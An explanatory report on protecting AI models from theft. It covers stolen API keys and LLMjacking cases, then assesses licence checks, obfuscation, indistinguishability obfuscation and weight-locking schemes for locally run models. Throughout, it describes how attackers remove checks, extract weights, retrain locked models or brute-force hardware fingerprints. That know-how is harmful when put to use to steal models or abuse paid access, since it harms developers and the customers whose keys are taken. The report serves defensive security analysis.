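AI developers already issue a great many API keys, which are long strings that a customer's program sends with each request to a hosted model so that the server can charge the right account. Like a product key, an API key works for anybody who has it. Unlike the volume key in Windows XP, it goes to the developer's server every time, so once the developer revokes it, the server can refuse the next request. API keys therefore show how much theft remains when guessing is impractical and revocation is quick.

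Many keys leak because programmers leave them in code they publish on the software-sharing website GitHub. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, a report by GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting such leaks, counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81% in a year. About 113,000 of them were keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The total also includes secrets for databases and other tools used alongside models. Those secrets leaked five times faster than those of the main model providers.

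The totals depend heavily on GitGuardian's methods. The company counted 23.8 million secrets of all kinds for 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that this count was not a census, and that finding a key does not show that it still worked or that anyone exploited it. daily.dev's *GitGuardian reports an 81% surge of AI service leaks* gives 29 million for 2025 and calls this a 34% increase, but that is only about 22% more than 23.8 million, so GitGuardian presumably recounted 2024.

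Of the secrets leaked in 2022 that GitGuardian found to be valid, 64% were still unrevoked in 2026, although their owners could have cancelled them at any time.

AI agents have begun to leak keys too. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings that looked like API keys in material from 101 agents. Some of these may have been fakes or examples, since the search matched only their format.

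Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that in February 2026 somebody used a stolen key to run up a bill of $82,314 for Google's Gemini models in roughly two days. The key belonged to a small company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on AI.

Larger companies have lost more. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the findings of *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a report by Google's security investigators on thefts of access to large language models. In some cases fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations ran up total charges of as much as $1 million before they cut off the access. In one case the thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second. These companies had called in investigators, so their losses are probably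 well above average.

Some thieves combine stolen keys behind a single gateway and sell access to it. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one such service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while leaving a victim with almost $1 million in costs. The buyers never receive a key, so they cannot leak one. In several cases Google investigated, the victim had never switched on any AI service. The thieves had stolen general credentials for its cloud account and enabled the models themselves.

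Criminals also use stolen keys to commit other crimes. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 and found a seller offering an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers, which Bitsight could not verify. For a developer worried about misuse, this matters more than the unpaid bills, because the requests appear to come from a customer it has already approved.

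The closest parallel to a leaked volume key is the theft of an API key from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Attackers stole the key in March 2026 and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000 (METR, 2026). A researcher had put the key on a personal cloud computer, where a flaw in an AI-written program silently switched off the login page. The key gave access only to public models.

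METR didn't notice sooner because its normal use was already enormous, and staff were used to running large experiments and seeing strange error messages. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no large bill to alert it, and that kind of key couldn't have a spending limit. Microsoft's volume keys also had heavy legitimate use and no limit on installations. The customers a developer trusts most are likely to have keys like this, which are also the most useful to a thief.

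After the theft, METR replaced its keys, added spending alerts where it could, and made its credentials expire sooner. Google's investigators recommend spending caps and limits on which models each key can use. Spending caps, like the activation limits on Microsoft's later Multiple Activation Keys, reduce the damage from a theft but don't prevent it. A large customer needs a high cap, which allows more damage.

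Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Lock*, assume that API keys leak more readily than models do, and suggest a second secret. They train a customer's version of a model to refuse any request that lacks a particular phrase, so that a thief with only the key gets nothing useful. This would help if only the key leaked, but the program that sends the key would often contain the phrase too, so somebody who copied one could copy both. A disgruntled employee, one of the threats they consider, might know both.

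### A stolen key for a local model

Suppose a developer gave customers a model's weights to run on their own computers, along with a random 128-bit licence key. Guessing the key would be infeasible. (Guessing the secret of a locked model, which performs well only with the right key, is a separate problem.) Checking keys for a signature or against a short list of issued codes would catch made-up ones. Theft and sharing would still be a problem, and a more serious one for a local model than for a hosted one.

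With a hosted model, every use of a stolen key costs somebody money. The Mexican company learned of the theft from a bill, and even METR eventually recognised that the extra traffic was not its own. A thief who runs a model locally uses their own computers and electricity, so the customer whose key was stolen pays nothing extra and sees no unusual traffic. The customer therefore has little chance of noticing the theft and little reason to look for it.

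Customers also have a financial reason not to share an API key, because they pay for its use by anyone they share it with. Someone with a flat-rate licence for a local model could pass the key to a sister company at no cost, as with a Windows XP volume key. Tying the key to particular machines would make sharing harder, but Microsoft's version identified machines by a rough hardware description that many PCs could match.

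If the developer did find out, it could revoke an API key within seconds, but a thief running the model locally would have no reason to fetch a new revocation list. An expiry date would help only if the thief's software still enforced it.

Some criminals already prefer open-weight models. Bitsight found that mentions of these models rose sharply on criminal forums as skilled members moved to models they could run on rented servers, where no provider checks requests, keeps logs or closes accounts. A licensed frontier model would be even more attractive if it came with a working key and no connection to its developer. Thieves have also begun to steal models. SiliconANGLE reports that one group stole a healthcare company's own model and drug research, and demanded money not to release them.

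## Removing the check and copying the weights

A thief with a leaked code can satisfy a licence check. Somebody who has the software on their own machine can also attack the check itself by reverse engineering it, which means studying the finished program to find out how it works. They may want to learn the rule that makes codes valid, so that they can write a key generator like the one for Quake, or to disable the check, so that the program runs with any code or with none.

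Digital signatures prevent key generators from producing valid licence keys, but they don't protect the code that checks the key. Someone who disassembles the program can find where it decides whether to keep running and change that code without knowing any secret. People defeated Windows activation again in 2025, after Microsoft had spent 24 years revising it.

Even the protection against forged codes needs upkeep. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and didn't name the affected schemes. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. A developer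 that signs licences today should therefore use one of those standards. The smallest signature in NIST's main scheme is about 2,400 bytes, or over 4,000 characters in the alphabet of a Windows XP key, which is too long to type but fits easily in a licence file.

The US National Security Agency had called for a faster move to the new standards three days earlier. It also wants organisations to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). This is difficult for a licence check on a disconnected machine, because the public key is part of the customer's copy of the software. If the signature scheme fails, somebody has to deliver a new copy, and the old one will keep accepting forged licences.

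### A model wrapped in a signature check

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) studies how a developer might let people run a model on their own machines while still approving every use. The name stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". Six of the twelve authors list an affiliation with the Sentient Foundation, which promotes the approach. Slides by Cheng (2025), also titled *OML*, describe the first version as a white paper for the start-up Sentient. The team therefore has an interest in showing that the idea can work, although the paper openly describes the versions that don't.

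The scheme is stricter than a product key because the user needs a new permission for each input. To run the model on an input x, the user's machine computes h(x), a short code derived from x, and sends it to the developer. If the developer approves, it signs h(x) with its secret key and returns the signature p, which serves as the permission. A permission for one input doesn't work for another, so a leaked one is of little use. But if h conceals the input, the developer can count and charge for uses but can't judge whether they are harmful.

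The simplest way to enforce this is to wrap the original model, M, in a signature check:

> M_oml(x, p) = M(x) if Verify(vk, h(x), p) is true, and ⊥ otherwise

Here M_oml is the wrapped model that customers receive, vk is the developer's public key, and ⊥ means the user gets no answer. An ordinary licence key has the same structure, except that one signed code covers every input.

Cheng and colleagues give this formula as an example of a design that fails. They assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read and change every part of the delivered program and model. The attacker can then find where the program branches between answering and refusing, remove the check, and keep M. A stronger signature does not prevent this, because the check is only placed in front of M, which gives the same answers without it.

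Cheng separates three attacks on a protected model. An attacker can remove the verification, tamper with its result so that a refusal counts as an approval, or counterfeit a permission. Cryptography gives provable security against counterfeiting, but the model may still be vulnerable to the other two attacks.

The paper turns these threats into two formal requirements. Both allow the attacker to obtain N approved answers and then set a test on a new input:

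- *Permission forgery resistance* means that the attacker can't produce a permission that gets a good answer from the protected model.
- *Model extraction resistance* means that the attacker can't build a separate model M′ that gives a good answer with no permission.

An answer is "good" if its distance from the original model's answer, d(M′(x), M(x)), is within a small tolerance. The wrapped model passes the forgery test if the signature scheme is sound, but it fails the extraction test completely because the attacker can hand over M.

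### One customer is enough

This weakness doesn't depend on the details of OML. It applies to any licence check that runs on a customer's machine, for three reasons:

1. To run a model, a machine must at some point hold the weights in usable form.
2. Whoever owns the machine can read what it holds.
3. Anyone who has read the weights can copy them and run them with software that makes no check.

Encrypting the weights file is worthwhile because it protects the file during delivery and if a disk is stolen. But ordinary software must decrypt the weights to run the model, so the machine needs the decryption key as well as the file. The machine's owner controls the operating system, can run programs with full privileges and can open up the hardware, so there is normally nowhere in the machine to hide the key or the decrypted weights.

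A developer could slow an attacker down by keeping the model's architecture secret, so that independent programs like llama.cpp could not run copied weights. But the licensed software carries out the whole calculation on the same machine, and a skilled person can work out the architecture by studying that software.

Each step of the argument has an exception. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted weights without decrypting them. Trusted execution environments are parts of a processor that hide their contents from the machine's owner, unless someone finds a flaw in them. A copy of a locked model should be of little use without its secret key.

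Homomorphic encryption is the cleanest of these in theory but is far too slow. Cheng and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as long as ordinary computing, so an answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. They consider it infeasible for full-scale language models today. The usual schemes for exact arithmetic also work only on whole numbers, so the weights must be rounded, which may make the answers worse. The answers come out encrypted and only the developer can decrypt them, so a customer would have to contact the developer for every answer and let the developer see it. Most customers who want a model on their own premises are trying to avoid this.

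Without one of these exceptions, the developer keeps control only while every licensee protects the weights. A single licensee that is willing to share them or has poor security can end that control. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance per year of leaking the weights, and the risks are independent. With n customers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten customers, 63% for a hundred and over 99.9% for a thousand. The 1% is invented, but the chance rises quickly with the number of customers whatever the starting point.

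The size of the file provides a little protection against hackers. Sending 200 gigabytes takes about 27 minutes at one gigabit per second, or four and a half hours at a tenth of that speed, so a customer that monitors its outgoing traffic might notice the transfer and cut it off. Size provides no protection against the customer itself, or an employee with the right access, because 200 gigabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive.

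### Why a program is easier to defend

The same argument applies to ordinary software, since people can copy and alter programs too. Software companies have still made money from licensed software, partly because a program offers its maker more ways to build in protection than model weights do.

A seller can put checks in many parts of a program and have some of them confirm that nobody has altered the others. It can also delay the effects of a failed check so that the cause is hard to trace. Anyone removing the checks has to find them all without breaking the features that customers want. If they miss one, the program may fail later, for example when somebody tries to print a report. They can't easily avoid the checks by writing a replacement program, because they would have to recreate the product itself.

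A model's weights are the product, and other programs can run them. An attacker who has the weights can therefore ignore every check in the licensed program, however many there are and however well the developer hid them. Cheng and colleagues also note that protection tools use the complex branching of ordinary software to disguise what it does, while a neural network is mostly one long, smooth calculation. They conclude that adapting the old tools won't be enough.

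A software seller can also improve its checks with every update, as Microsoft did with Service Pack 1. Someone has to defeat the new checks each time, and people who keep the old pirated version miss the security fixes. An AI developer can update the program that loads its weights, but this has no effect on weights that somebody has already copied.

When a developer releases a better model, a thief would have to steal it separately. This limits the commercial damage from a theft, because customers who want the latest version still have to pay. It does much less to limit misuse, because a model that can help with a serious crime can still do so after its successor comes out.

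### Scrambling the software

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it works as before but is hard to understand or alter. An attacker can remove the check from a wrapped model because the two are separate, so the obvious response is to try mixing them together through obfuscation.

Cheng gives the example of ReLU, a step in many neural networks that replaces every negative number with zero, written max(x, 0). The developer could make a failed signature check change this step to max(x, 1), so that every number below one becomes one. The model would still run, but its answers would be poor. Because no single step would stop the program, an attacker would have no obvious place to start.

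The developer can then disguise the rest of the program by rearranging its blocks, adding branches and instructions that do nothing useful, and hiding the numbers used in the signature check. It can also disguise the model, for example by renaming its parts, hiding the weights inside the program, or adding extra layers. A developer could do all of this today without adding much running time. However, a compiler, the tool that turns the code a programmer writes into machine instructions, may remove some of these disguises.

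Cheng and colleagues rate this approach poorly against an attacker with white-box access. They distinguish static analysis, in which the attacker studies the program without running it, from dynamic analysis, in which the attacker runs it and observes its behaviour, including the contents of memory. Disguising the program's text mainly hinders static analysis, because the running program still has to do the model's arithmetic with something equivalent to the original weights. In the ReLU example, the weights are unchanged, and every standard framework contains the ordinary version of ReLU.

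They expect a dedicated team to break any such obfuscation eventually, and note that many skilled people would try if the model were valuable. Obfuscation can still delay attackers and discourage the less determined ones, which may be enough against casual copying. But a frontier developer also has to worry about criminal groups and governments, and the protection fails if any one of them breaks it.

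As a compromise, they suggest keeping a small but essential part of the model in protected hardware or under encryption, and obfuscating the rest. An attacker who extracted the rest would then have to rebuild the missing part, perhaps by training a substitute on examples of its inputs and outputs. How well this protects the model depends on how many examples the attacker needs, which depends on which part the developer hides. Protecting a very small part takes few resources, but an attacker may be able to replace it easily.

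### Could a perfect disguise exist?

Practical obfuscation has a poor record, but that alone doesn't show that a better method is impossible. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) studied the question mathematically in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*. They began with a demanding definition, under which an obfuscated program should be a "virtual black box". Anything people can efficiently work out from its code, they could also work out by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs.

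If an obfuscator achieved this, a customer with the obfuscated model on its own computer would learn no more about the weights than a customer who sends questions to the developer's server. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in a simplified form. Take a program that contains three long random secrets, a, b and c, and follows these rules:

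- If the input is a, output b.
- If the input is itself a program, and that program turns a into b, output c.
- Otherwise, output nothing.

Somebody who can only try inputs will almost certainly never see c, because they would have to guess a, or write a program that turns a into b without knowing either. Somebody who has the code can give the program a copy of itself. The copy turns a into b, so the program outputs c. This works however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled the code, because the scrambled version must still do the same thing. The code therefore always reveals something that trying inputs does not.

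The full proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof doesn't need this assumption for efficient obfuscators, because an efficient obfuscator could itself be used to build a one-way function. Barak and colleagues also extended the result to obfuscators that preserve a program's behaviour only approximately, and to those that need to handle only very simple types of circuit. One such type has a few layers of units that add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold, much as early artificial neurons did.

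The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for every program, but its proof relies on a contrived program with no commercial use. An obfuscator might still be able to protect a language model with a signature check. However, Goldwasser and Kalai found in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that the impossibility probably extends beyond contrived programs if the attacker has additional information. A licensee would usually have some, such as valid permissions and the answers that came with them.

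In a plain-language essay on the result, Barak contrasts obfuscators with digital signatures. Cryptographers have an exact definition of a secure signature, so they can state what a scheme promises and sometimes prove that breaking it would mean solving a famous hard problem. Obfuscators then had only what he calls "fuzzy security", in which somebody builds one, an industry adopts it, somebody else breaks it, and the cycle starts again. He adds that testing helps little, because attackers deliberately look for cases that the testers didn't think of. A wrapped model uses both a signature and an obfuscator, and only the signature has well-defined security.

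Customers can learn about a model from its answers, even if it runs inside a perfect black box. Theorem 1 in the OML paper uses this to rule out perfect security against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved queries. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the attacker can query every one and store the answers in a table that replaces the model. Otherwise, the attacker can query N random inputs and fit a new model to the answers. If the original belongs to the family of models the attacker is searching, the copy's average error shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

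These are extreme assumptions. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-piece prompts, so nobody will ever complete the table. An attacker with unlimited computing power wouldn't need the table, since they could find the developer's secret signing key by trying every possibility. The theorem shows only that absolute guarantees are impossible, and it applies equally to models on the developer's own servers. A companion result estimates how many answers a developer can safely approve.

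### Indistinguishability obfuscation

After ruling out the virtual black box, Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal, now called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If two programs are the same size and compute the same function, nobody with realistic computing power should be able to tell which one they have after obfuscation.

Such an obfuscator could exist, at least if its running time were unlimited. It could list every program of the given size in alphabetical order and output the first that computes the right function. It would then give the same output for any two programs of that size that do the same thing. In 2001, nobody knew how to do this efficiently.

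Barak and colleagues showed that an efficient iO scheme hides the differences between programs essentially as well as any other obfuscator could. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), Goldwasser and Rothblum made this connection precise by showing that, for efficient obfuscators, iO is equivalent to the best possible obfuscation. So if some method can conceal a licence check inside a model, iO can too, though this result doesn't establish whether any method can.

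Garg and colleagues later produced the first candidate scheme for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) of all circuits. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai based a scheme on assumptions long studied by cryptographers. *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2025) calls this result a landmark. Most researchers now have good reason to believe that iO is possible.

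Theorem 2 of the OML paper builds on this. It assumes that iO exists for the kind of model in question and that nobody can forge the developer's signatures. The developer replaces the wrapped model's refusal with meaningless noise, obfuscates the whole program with iO and publishes the result. According to the theorem, this protects against both forgery and extraction.

Obfuscation doesn't change what a program computes, so an attacker who gets a good answer to a new question must have supplied a permission that passed the check. That would require forging a signature, which the argument assumes attackers can't do.

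Cheng and colleagues' argument about extraction has a gap. They compare the wrapped model with another program that computes the same function but has the check and the model tangled together. Because of iO, attackers can't tell the obfuscated versions apart, so a technique that strips the check from one would also work on the other. They treat this as a contradiction on the grounds that the tangled program resists such separation, but they don't prove that it does. The technique might work on both without violating iO, which guarantees only that the two are about equally hard to attack.

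To show that the model is hidden, one would want to compare the wrapped version with a program that doesn't contain the model and always outputs noise. But the two programs compute different functions, because a user with a valid permission gets a real answer from the first and noise from the second. Barak and colleagues had pointed out that iO gives no guarantee in advance about such programs.

Their paper also defines a stronger tool, the differing-inputs obfuscator, which might help to repair the argument. It hides the difference between two programs as long as an input on which they differ is hard to find. For the wrapped model and the noise program, finding such an input means forging a permission. The tool could plausibly protect the model from somebody who has never had a valid permission, but a paying customer has many. Theorem 2 also assumes only ordinary iO, not this stronger tool.

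Speed is a more immediate obstacle. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, welcomed the theoretical breakthrough but called it "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking several days. For one early family of schemes, *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* reports that obfuscating a program of size s increased its size to an amount proportional to s¹⁰·⁹², which researchers later reduced to s⁵. Even at s⁵, a program of 1,000 steps would grow to on the order of 10¹⁵ steps, and a large language model performs many billions of steps for each word.

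Newer schemes grow much more slowly, and under certain conditions some are close to proportional to the size of the program. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces one of the most computationally demanding stages with simple matrix multiplication, yet it opens by saying that iO "remains far from practical". PSE's *Machina iO*, a roadmap for building a usable version, put the project at 10% complete in 2026, with the team still working on how to multiply encrypted numbers. Cheng and colleagues use iO only to show what would be sufficient in principle, and they don't recommend it as a way to protect a model today.

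## Models that work properly only with a key

A locked model performs well only when the user supplies a secret key. Without the key, it still runs but gives poor answers. The key is used in the model's calculation itself, so there is no separate check to remove. Locked models challenge the premise that a customer's machine must hold the weights in usable form, which is the basis for arguing that the customer can copy them.

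*Turn Passive to Active* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviews 17 designs for controlling who can use a model. All of them separate authorised users from everybody else, and eight also tell one authorised user from another, which a seller needs to find out whose key has leaked. In one of those eight, by Tang and colleagues, the model works properly only when the customer enters a valid serial number, so the design is close to a product key built into the model.

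Three designs from 2020 and 2021 show how such locks work. Their inventors tested all three on image classifiers using CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, where random guessing scores 10%. The models had at most 23 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large language model, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Encrypting every weight

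Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, encrypt each weight of a trained model separately:

1. The developer chooses a master key.
2. A key schedule, which is a fixed procedure for stretching one key into many, produces a different key kᵢ for each weight wᵢ.
3. The program writes wᵢ as a string of bits and flips the bits wherever kᵢ has a 1. This operation is called XOR and has the symbol ⊕.
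4. It looks up the result in an S-box, a fixed table that swaps each pattern of bits for another, and stores the new pattern as the locked weight w′ᵢ.

With S for the S-box and S⁻¹ for the same table read backwards, locking and unlocking are:

> w′ᵢ = S[wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ]  and  wᵢ = S⁻¹[w′ᵢ] ⊕ kᵢ

The S-box and key schedule come from AES, a standard encryption method. AES itself repeats steps like these ten or more times, so its well-studied security doesn't automatically carry over to Deep-Lock.

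Alam and Mukhopadhyay locked three classifiers, the largest with 1,250,858 weights. With the right key, each model was as accurate as before. With 100 randomly chosen wrong keys, the models did no better on average than guessing. Unlocking added little time for the two smaller models but noticeably more for the largest.

The Deep-Lock paper contrasts its method with software product keys, where an attacker can bypass the key check and then find the unlocked product in memory. Deep-Lock needs the master key for every query, so the paper says the unlocked model is never left in memory. However, the program still has to calculate the original weights to use them, and someone who controls the machine could observe this. Doing so takes more work than copying a file, but it doesn't require breaking the encryption.

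### Scrambling the input

In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) leave the weights unencrypted and scramble the pictures instead. They divide each picture into square blocks. A block of four by four pixels contains 48 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. They shuffle the numbers in every block into the same order, which is determined by the secret key. The developer trains the model only on shuffled pictures, and users must shuffle each new picture the same way before giving it to the model.

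This challenges the premise more directly than Deep-Lock does, because the machine never holds weights that work well on ordinary pictures. The model also runs at its normal speed.

A block of M by M pixels has (3M²)! possible orders, where the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers from 1 to 3M². The researchers tried three block sizes. The same network scored 95.45% without protection.

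| Block size | Possible keys | Accuracy with the right key | With a wrong key | With unscrambled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4.8 × 10⁸ | 94.70% | 25.84% | 34.39% |
| 4 × 4 | 1.2 × 10⁶¹ | 92.26% | 20.01% | 27.11% |
| 8 × 8 | About 10³⁵⁶ | 86.98% | 14.98% | 15.70% |

Larger blocks allow more keys but make the model less accurate, even for paying customers. The smallest blocks reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they allow only 480 million keys, few enough for a computer to try them all.

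Counting the possible keys may also overstate the security of the larger blocks. A wrong product key fails outright, but the model still scored well above 10% with a wrong key. If a partly correct key gives partly correct answers, an attacker could start with a poor guess and gradually improve it. AprilPyone and Kiya recognised this possibility and left it for future work.

A developer who wants to change the key has to retrain the model, because the key was part of its training. Giving each customer a different key would mean training a separate model for each one, which is possible for a small classifier but far too expensive for a frontier model.

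### Changing a few dozen weights

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *AdvParams* that a developer could ruin a finished model by changing very few of its weights. Their method changes those weights to increase the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's answers are, whereas ordinary training adjusts weights to reduce it.

The developer runs 300 labelled pictures through the model and works out which weight in a chosen layer has the greatest effect on the loss. It changes that weight by

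> η = θ × sign(∂L/∂w) × (max W − min W)

where L is the loss, w is the selected weight, and W is the set of all weights in the layer. The sign makes the change go in the direction that increases the loss. With θ = 0.07, each change equals 7% of the range of weights in the layer. The developer repeats the step, keeping the altered weights within a normal range so that they don't stand out, until the loss passes a chosen threshold. The secret key is the list of altered positions and the amounts to subtract.

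On CIFAR-10, changing 47 of 850,864 weights reduced accuracy from 92.02% to 10.86%. On a collection of German traffic signs, changing 48 of more than 23 million weights reduced accuracy from 94.85% to 6.94%. Subtracting the changes restored the original model exactly.

Locking a model this way requires no training, so a developer could cheaply give each customer a differently locked copy. But an attacker without the key still has more than 99.99% of the original weights.

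### Repairing a locked model by retraining

An attacker who can't find the key can try to repair the model by training it further on their own examples. All three teams tested this attack on CIFAR-10.

| Lock | Accuracy with the key | Without the right key | After retraining | Pictures the attacker had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and Mukhopadhyay | Same as before locking | About 10% | About 10% | 5,000 |
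| AprilPyone and Kiya, 4 × 4 blocks | 92.26% | 20.01% | 45.46% | 1,000 |
| Xue and colleagues | 92.02% | 10.86% | 43.80% | 1,000 |

Xue and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew their method and tried to undo the changes without the key. The attacker raised the model's accuracy to 62.03%, recovering nearly two-thirds of what the lock had removed. They call AdvParams robust because the repaired model was still much worse than the original. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop a competitor from selling the stolen model, but it would be less reassuring to a developer worried about even a partly working copy.

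The retraining test may also have ended too early. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, accuracy rose from 44.02% to 51.14% in the last ten of 100 passes through the attacker's pictures, and it might have kept rising with more passes.

Deep-Lock's result looks much stronger, but an attacker could discard the locked weights and train a new model on the same 5,000 pictures, which would almost certainly beat random guessing. A fair test would compare the repaired model with this new one, and the lock has worked if the stolen weights give the attacker no advantage. None of the three papers makes this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 40–60% accuracy in the other tests came from the stolen weights.

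The experiments also provide little evidence of how much computing power it would take to repair a large language model. That would be an attacker's main obstacle, since text to train on is easy to find. Stealing the file might be worthwhile for a well-funded attacker if the repair took 1% of the computing power used in the original training, but would hardly be worthwhile if it took half.

### Taking the key from the hardware

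A customer can easily pass on a key that is just a number in a file. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tried to tie the model to particular chips instead. They distinguish soft locks, which make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware, from hard locks, which make it useless there.

Their soft locks exploit differences in what chips do efficiently. Some can skip weights that are zero, and some handle number formats that others don't. The developer trains the model to work in an authorised setting a and fail in an unauthorised setting u, by minimising

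> L(fₐ(x), y) + λ(ε − L(fᵤ(x), y))²

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, and f is the model in the given setting. The first part is the usual loss. The second part is smallest when the loss in the unauthorised setting equals a chosen high value ε, and λ sets the weight of this part. Clifford and colleagues used ε = 5. For comparison, giving ten classes equal probability produces a loss of about 2.3.

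In one test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the locked model kept its accuracy of 78% in the authorised setting. Setting a quarter of its weights to zero reduced accuracy by 77 percentage points. Some other locks failed. One that was meant to separate two 8-bit number formats reduced accuracy by about 40 points even in the authorised setting, and switching to the other format reduced it by only six or seven more.

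Soft locks offer modest protection even when they work, because ordinary hardware can imitate the authorised kind in software. The researchers found that this imitation made OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, run about half as fast. They tested only speed on this model and did not lock it. A business might pay for a licence to avoid the slowdown, but a criminal could tolerate it.

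Hard locks encrypt the weights with a key derived from a hardware fingerprint, a measurement that should be the same on authorised machines and different on others. Windows activation also measured the hardware, but it only compared the result with a stored value, so an attacker could remove the comparison. In a hard-locked model, the weights can't be decrypted without the correct measurement.

### How hard the hardware key is to guess

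The security of a hard lock depends on the fingerprint's entropy. A fingerprint with b bits of entropy is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2ᵇ values, so each extra bit doubles the work. Clifford and colleagues estimated that trying every fingerprint on a small test model would take 0.3 × 2ᵇ seconds of processor time with ordinary AES encryption.

In a poster from April 2025, Clifford and colleagues compared two ways to fingerprint a chip. The clock fingerprint counts how many clock cycles a graphics processor takes to add numbers repeatedly, and they give it less than 20 bits of entropy. The memory fingerprint uses the pattern of ones and zeros that appears in SRAM, a type of memory, when it is switched on. Tiny manufacturing differences make each chip's pattern different, and they give this fingerprint more than 256 bits.

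Trying every possibility on one processor would take less than four days at 20 bits and more than 10⁶⁹ years at 256 bits. But the memory fingerprint needs firmware support that is missing, according to the poster, so the weaker clock fingerprint is easier to use. The clock fingerprint was the same on different graphics cards built around the same chip, so it identifies a family of chips rather than a particular customer's machine.

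The researchers found a way to make each guess take longer to check. Real weights usually cluster around zero, whereas decrypting with a wrong key produces evenly spread numbers, so an attacker can quickly reject a wrong guess. To prevent this, they convert the weights to evenly spread numbers before encrypting them, and store the information needed to convert them back. Every wrong key then produces numbers that look like weights, and the attacker has to run the model to find out whether they work. This raised the time per guess from 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, so trying every possible 20-bit fingerprint would take about 16 days instead of under four.

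They expect the method to help more with larger models, which take longer to run, but the benefit may still be limited. The computation a language model needs for each piece of text grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights. If a guess took 10,000 times as long, that would only equal adding about 13 bits to the fingerprint.

A developer could avoid this problem by choosing a random 256-bit key, which nobody could guess. The key would then no longer be tied to the hardware, so a customer could pass it on. But a customer with authorised hardware can also measure its clock fingerprint and pass that on. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to authorised hardware, and warn that none of their locks provides security on its own.

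### Locks from 2025 and 2026

Developers update their models often, and an update can accidentally remove a lock. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADALOC, which aims to solve this problem. It ranks the neurons in each layer (groups of weights that work together) by the total size of their weights, removes the top 5%, and uses the removed weights as the key. Later updates change only the key, so the rest of the model stays the same and remains useless without it.

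They tested it on image classifiers and on three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. On CIFAR-100, one image model scored 88.88% with the key and 1.02% without it. A version of BERT that sorted news articles into four topics fell from 87.2% to 25.3% without the key, about the same as guessing.

They also tested AdvParams on a model that they had locked and then retrained for CIFAR-100. The retrained model scored 87.35% with the key and 87.01% without it, so retraining had almost completely removed the lock. ADALOC held up better against an attacker who retrained the model on up to 20% of the original kind of data. The attacker scored at most 6.1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST, which have ten each. As with the older locks, the attacker could instead have started from a public model, since the researchers built all their image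 models from publicly available ones. A developer's best model might have no comparable public substitute.

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for the collapse, based on an upper limit on how much the model's output can vary. If the key contains the largest weights in each layer, and these are a fraction α of that layer's weights, then removing them multiplies that limit by at most (1 − α)ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. For α = 0.05 and 12 layers, this is 0.54. The experiments are better evidence that the lock works, because a lower limit alone doesn't show that the model is useless. A classifier picks the category with the highest score, so halving every score would leave its answers unchanged.

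ADALOC's key is also much larger than a product key. A key containing 5% of the weights of a 100-billion-weight model would take up about ten gigabytes. The developer would effectively be splitting the model into two files and keeping the smaller one secret.

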